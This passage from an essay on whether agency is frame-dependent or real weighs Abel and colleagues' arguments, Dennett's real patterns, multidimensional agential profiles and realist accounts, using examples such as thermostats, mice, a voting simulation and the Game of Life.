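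Some lists of variables are also faulty. The paper advises that a variable's values should cover every possible outcome without overlapping, and that one variable's value should never rule out another's by logic alone. "The foot lifted" and "the foot stayed down" therefore can't be separate variables.

### Four commitments

Abel and colleagues argue more generally in "Agency Is Frame-Dependent" that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, and that the choices making up the frame are arbitrary. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, separate goals from adaptation to get four conditions, and argue that each requires a choice.

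To illustrate the choice of boundary, Abel and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Nan Jiang of a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. The boundary can go around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. The program acts partly at random if the generator is inside the boundary, but responds predictably to the numbers it receives if the generator is outside. To the objection that a new boundary simply picks out a new system, Abel and colleagues reply that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

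An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. Defining the condition precisely requires a causal model, and Abel and colleagues, citing Kenton's team, note that the result depends on the model's variables.

The argument about goals is the most important of the four. Every system fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20", and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward that is always zero fits every system, just as even the doorbell counted as an agent under a constant utility. To exclude such goals, an investigator needs a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or asking whether the goal helps predict what the system does.

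Finally, a policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change, because it always gives the same output for the same input. Similarly, even a learning animal looks unchanging if we rewrite its changing policy as a fixed one.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

These arguments show that a claim about agency is incomplete until someone specifies the frame, but not that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Two of the four conclusions are only that at least two frames give different answers, and one of those frames could still be much better than the other. Similarly, Greenland looks about as large as Africa on a common type of world map and far smaller on others, but that doesn't make their relative size a matter of choice.

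Abel and colleagues themselves compare frames when they suggest that it might be better to regard the wall as having no source of action. They also ask which principles for choosing frames are defensible, and mention usefulness as a candidate. If such a principle is right, the choice of frame isn't arbitrary.

Experiments can rule out many of the odd goals. Suppose someone rewires the building so that the broken thermostat's usual signal heats the room to 30 degrees. A system whose goal was to keep the room at 20 degrees, and which could learn of the change, would send a different signal, but the broken thermostat sends the same one. We could still say that its goal is to send that signal, but this only restates what it does. Abel and colleagues allow for such experiments when they write that behaviour leaves the reward undetermined "without intervention". *A Behavioural and Representational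 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions. The observer must be able to design new environments, everything relevant must be observable, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly.

The zero reward is compatible with any result, so no experiment can rule it out. Jørgensen and colleagues write that a constant utility makes no false predictions, but no substantial ones either. The zero reward therefore isn't a serious rival to the hypothesis that a mouse wants cheese, which would be wrong if the cheese were moved and the mouse then ignored it.

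Boundaries can be better or worse too. In the comments on *We are confused about agency*, a forum post about research on the theory of agents, one commenter argued that the separation between an agent and its surroundings comes from how we frame our observations. Another replied that the bonds within a chair are stronger than the bonds between the chair and the floor, and that far more information flows within each commenter's brain than between them. The first answered that people can describe such differences only by using some model of the world. That is true, but we also need a unit to say how heavy a stone is, and its weight doesn't depend on our having one. By the second commenter's standard, a boundary around the whole animal is more natural than one around a reflex arc, which constantly exchanges signals with the rest of the spinal cord.

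People still have to choose a question, such as what an installed thermostat will do or what its makers would have built. The question they choose then determines much of the frame.

### What velocity has and agency lacks

The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where velocity is the standard example of something relative. Suppose a train moves at 30 metres per second and a passenger walks forward along it at 1 metre per second. Her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. At everyday speeds, the conversion is:

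velocity relative to the platform = velocity relative to the train + velocity of the train

Anyone can use this rule to work out what the other observer will measure. The observers also agree about some things, such as how much faster the walker is moving than a seated passenger. The passenger has velocity 0 in one frame and 30 in the other, so both observers find a difference of 1 metre per second.

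Abel and colleagues say they have no rigorous definition of a frame, and leave a formal proof of their claim to later work. At present, nobody can take a verdict about an ant in one frame and calculate the verdict in every other frame. Velocity is relative, but its value isn't arbitrary once the frame is fixed, so the comparison with physics doesn't support the word "arbitrary".

Jørgensen and colleagues supply part of what is missing, a condition for when a coarse description is faithful to a detailed one. It needs a rule τ that translates detailed outcomes into coarse ones, and a rule ω that does the same for interventions. For each intervention *y* that the rules cover:

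P(τ(*V*) | do(*y*)) = P*(*V** | do(ω(*y*)))

*V* stands for the detailed variables, *V** for the coarse ones, and P* for the coarse model's probabilities. On the left, one intervenes on the detailed system and then translates the outcome. On the right, one translates the intervention and uses the coarse model to predict the outcome, which must agree with the result on the left.

They tried an approximate version in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own utility. They compared the errors with those from predicting that pollution would stay the same:

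| How each country votes | Error if countries are agents | Error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the effect of their votes on others | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| The median vote wins | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| A random citizen decides | 5.08 | 4.65 |

The researchers chose to draw the boundary around countries and chose the form of the utility, but not the result, which was good for two voting systems and bad for the third. The failure is weaker evidence than the successes, because a random choice is hard to predict anyway and the neural network that learned the translation may have missed a better one. Unlike the rule for velocities, this translation goes only one way, because nobody can recover 1,000 citizens from a model of five countries.

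*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) distinguishes more explicitly between what the observer chooses and what is a fact about the system. The observer chooses a "good set", the states in which things are as they should be. Another observer could choose a different set, and so attribute different norms and beliefs to the same system. The theorem also requires a regulating set, a collection of good states that the system and its environment never leave once they are in it. Suppose an observer chooses as good the states of a thermostat and a room in winter where the temperature is between 18 and 22 degrees. Given that choice, it is a physical fact that a regulating set exists if the heater works normally, and that none exists if the heater cools the room.

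### Does the mouse want cheese or mozzarella?

The best recent case for the sceptics is in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard. They ask whether a mouse with the goal of eating cheese wants this piece, any piece, only mozzarella, or just an end to its hunger. Adding a condition to a goal always gives a slightly different goal. Several interpretations may also predict behaviour well, each in its own context, and on an account like Dennett's they can be equally valid. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

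Looking inside the system doesn't necessarily help. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a program to identify which task a network had learned from its weights. The program did no better than chance. They took this as a sign that many internal arrangements can serve the same goal, though they admitted that the result might be due to the type of program they used. But anyone could probably have sorted the networks by running them on examples from both tasks, so the networks behaved differently even though the program couldn't distinguish them by their weights.

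The problem of mozzarella is a real problem about which goal the mouse has, rather than whether it has one. An experimenter can rule out some candidate goals by offering the mouse two cheeses. She will never narrow them down to one, but every remaining candidate may still distinguish the mouse from a stone. Similarly, hikers can disagree about how many peaks a mountain has without doubting that it is a mountain. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite Jonathan Hill and colleagues, who defended the contrary view in 2025 that goal-directedness is a phenomenon in its own right, whether or not it is useful for explaining anything.

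### Real patterns

Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a position between the view that agency depends entirely on the observer and the view that it is a hidden property inside the system. Dennett held that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. The description may have exceptions, as long as the description and its exceptions together are still shorter than the full list.

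Suppose a mouse makes 1,000 choices between left and right, and we know where the food was each time. Listing the choices takes 1,000 bits. If the mouse went towards the food 90% of the time, we can state that rule and then record the exceptions, which takes about 469 bits with an efficient code. This saves 0.53 bits per choice, the same figure that MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives for such a system. If the mouse went towards the food half the time, the rule saves nothing, and there is no pattern of that kind to find.

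Dennett also used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on their eight neighbours. One arrangement of five cells, the "glider", reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. The rules are stated only in terms of cells, but someone who notices gliders can predict much of what will happen with far less work than calculating every cell, and her predictions about where a glider will be can be wrong.

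This position allows for ties. Another observer might notice that the mouse went to the warmer side 85% of the time, which reduces the list to about 610 bits. Both patterns are real, and if experiments never separated them, Dennett would see no need for a further fact about which one the mouse was really following. Observers still can't describe the mouse however they like, because the mouse's choices determine how much each pattern shortens the list.

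Dennett's view gains support if investigators who start from different frames keep finding that the same systems are much easier to predict as agents, including in new conditions. A counterexample would be two systems that were equally predictable as agents in every possible circumstance, when we still had good reason to count only one as an agent. Butlin's two game-playing programs, one that learned from its own results and one that learned by copying, come closest to such a pair. They are a counterexample only if one accepts that a system's history matters to whether it is an agent.

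### Clusters and dimensions

One participant in the forum discussion could easily point out agents, and described them as an "empirical cluster" of things that share properties such as learning and planning. The philosopher Richard Boyd explained biological species in a similar way. Dogs share many features because of common ancestry and interbreeding, though no single feature is essential to being a dog. On this view, "agent" can be a useful scientific category with vague edges.

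To test whether agency is a cluster of features that tend to occur together, researchers could score 160 systems on four features: self-maintenance, adaptation to consequences, representation of outcomes and planning. If each feature occurred in half the systems, independently of the others, about 10 systems would have all four, 10 would have none and 140 would have a mixture. If agency is a cluster, far fewer would have a mixture. The sample would have to include many borderline cases, because a survey of only people and rocks would show a perfect cluster even if agency isn't one.

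*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper, updated 2026) treats agency as several dimensions. It lists seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Each comes in degrees, so a system has an "agential profile" rather than a single score. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency. A sponge larva can't plan and has only the precursor of a nervous system, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A grain of sand in a current may follow a similar path, but it has none of the seven capacities. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva is an agent of a limited kind, or that a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room is one.

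Profiles help when two systems are good at different things. A frozen game-playing program has detailed expectations about its score but no longer learns. An isolated spinal cord learns, but nobody has shown that it expects anything. The question of which is "more of an agent" may have no correct answer, even though every entry in the two profiles has one.

Chai and Railton also say that the seven capacities form a "functional kind", because together they enable a system to pursue goals across time and changing circumstances. But they partly define the capacities in terms of one another, so some of the clustering follows from the definitions. For example, they define learning as revising expectations after a surprise, so a spinal cord without expectations can't score on learning at all. To find out how much clustering occurs in nature, researchers would have to measure learning without reference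 to expectations, for instance as any lasting change that depends on consequences. If the capacities then occurred in every combination, that would be evidence for dimensions without clusters.

A vague boundary for agency doesn't prevent firm answers about clearer cases. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) looks for a condition that every agent must meet, and argues that behaviour alone is a poor guide because even the best poker player can lose through bad luck. If such a condition is right, it can rule out some systems even if people never agree on what is sufficient for agency.

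### Animals as a real category

Helen Steward's *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) defends a much stronger realism. On her account, an agent settles what parts of its body do at the time it acts, and earlier events haven't settled it. She also requires some form of subjectivity and at least simple states such as wanting and perceiving. Many animals qualify, she thinks, and their agency doesn't depend on how useful it is to describe them as agents, since they were hunting and fleeing long before anyone could describe them that way.

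Realists can also object that adopting a frame is itself something an agent does. If a mouse is an agent only relative to an observer's frame, the observer's agency seems to need a second observer, and so on. This objection is weaker than it looks, because someone who measures a train's velocity also has a velocity only relative to something else, and nobody concludes from this that absolute velocity exists.

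*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) favours realism about agency over the intentional stance because the stance doesn't explain how an action starts. It proposes that agents have laws of their own at a coarser level than physics. *A Matter of Time* (2026) bases the fact about where agency begins on self-maintenance. On its account, a machine gets its goal from a designer, whereas a living organisation generates its own first goal, to remain viable. Agency in the paper's strong sense also requires the system to adjust how it interacts with the world in light of what has not yet happened.

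These realists agree that there is a correct answer, but they disagree about what it is and need different evidence. By the standard of *A Matter of Time*, an ant has a goal of its own because it repairs its body, and experiments on whether it anticipates results could settle whether it meets the rest. Steward's account would need evidence that an animal's complete earlier state leaves open whether it will make a movement, and that the animal, not chance, settles whether it does. None of the experiments on spinal cords, chicks or ants bears on this. If earlier events turned out to settle every movement, her account would imply that nothing is an agent, not even a person, and many philosophers would take that as a reason to reject it.

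### A confused idea, or a word with several uses

The post *We are confused about agency* takes its title from a slogan common among researchers in the theory of agents. It argues that the slogan is probably wrong, with about 65% confidence, and compares agency to life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution, but use many different mechanisms, so a biologist can understand life well without a neat definition of it. One critic replied that the standard theory, on which agents maximise expected utility, has enough anomalies to suggest that a better theory remains to be found, as was the case for space and time before Einstein. Another pointed out that biologists in 1900 didn't know how genes regulate one another, and so lacked concepts they needed without realising it.

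If the critics are right, a future theory may classify the cases differently, as biologists once reclassified whales as mammals rather than fish. A single theory that predicted something new about both ideal and limited agents would be evidence for this. The writer didn't expect such a theory for limited agents, and nobody in the discussion produced one.

Some of the disagreement is certainly verbal. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some biologists equate agency with self-maintenance and some AI researchers extend it to thermostats, while the paper reserves the word for deliberation with a model of the world. In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing for such cases by dropping the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains.

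In the forum discussion, a commenter went through a list of possible agents and accepted an ant swarm and a rocket that steers by continually estimating its position. The commenter considered the thermostat a very weak agent or none, and rejected evolution. If the rocket's steering rule is fixed, Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes the rocket. Without using the word "agent", both sides can agree that the rocket corrects its course and would keep using the same rule if its fins began to work in reverse, which leaves them nothing to argue about. But a disagreement about the fighting ant remains, because people may differ on whether anything inside it stands for the queen's safety.

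None of this is enough to show that there is no fact at all about where agency begins. That would require, for every frame in which a system is an agent, another frame that gives the opposite answer and predicts equally well what the system does when its circumstances change. The zero reward doesn't meet this requirement because it predicts nothing, and in the voting simulation the agent description failed under one voting system after succeeding under two others.
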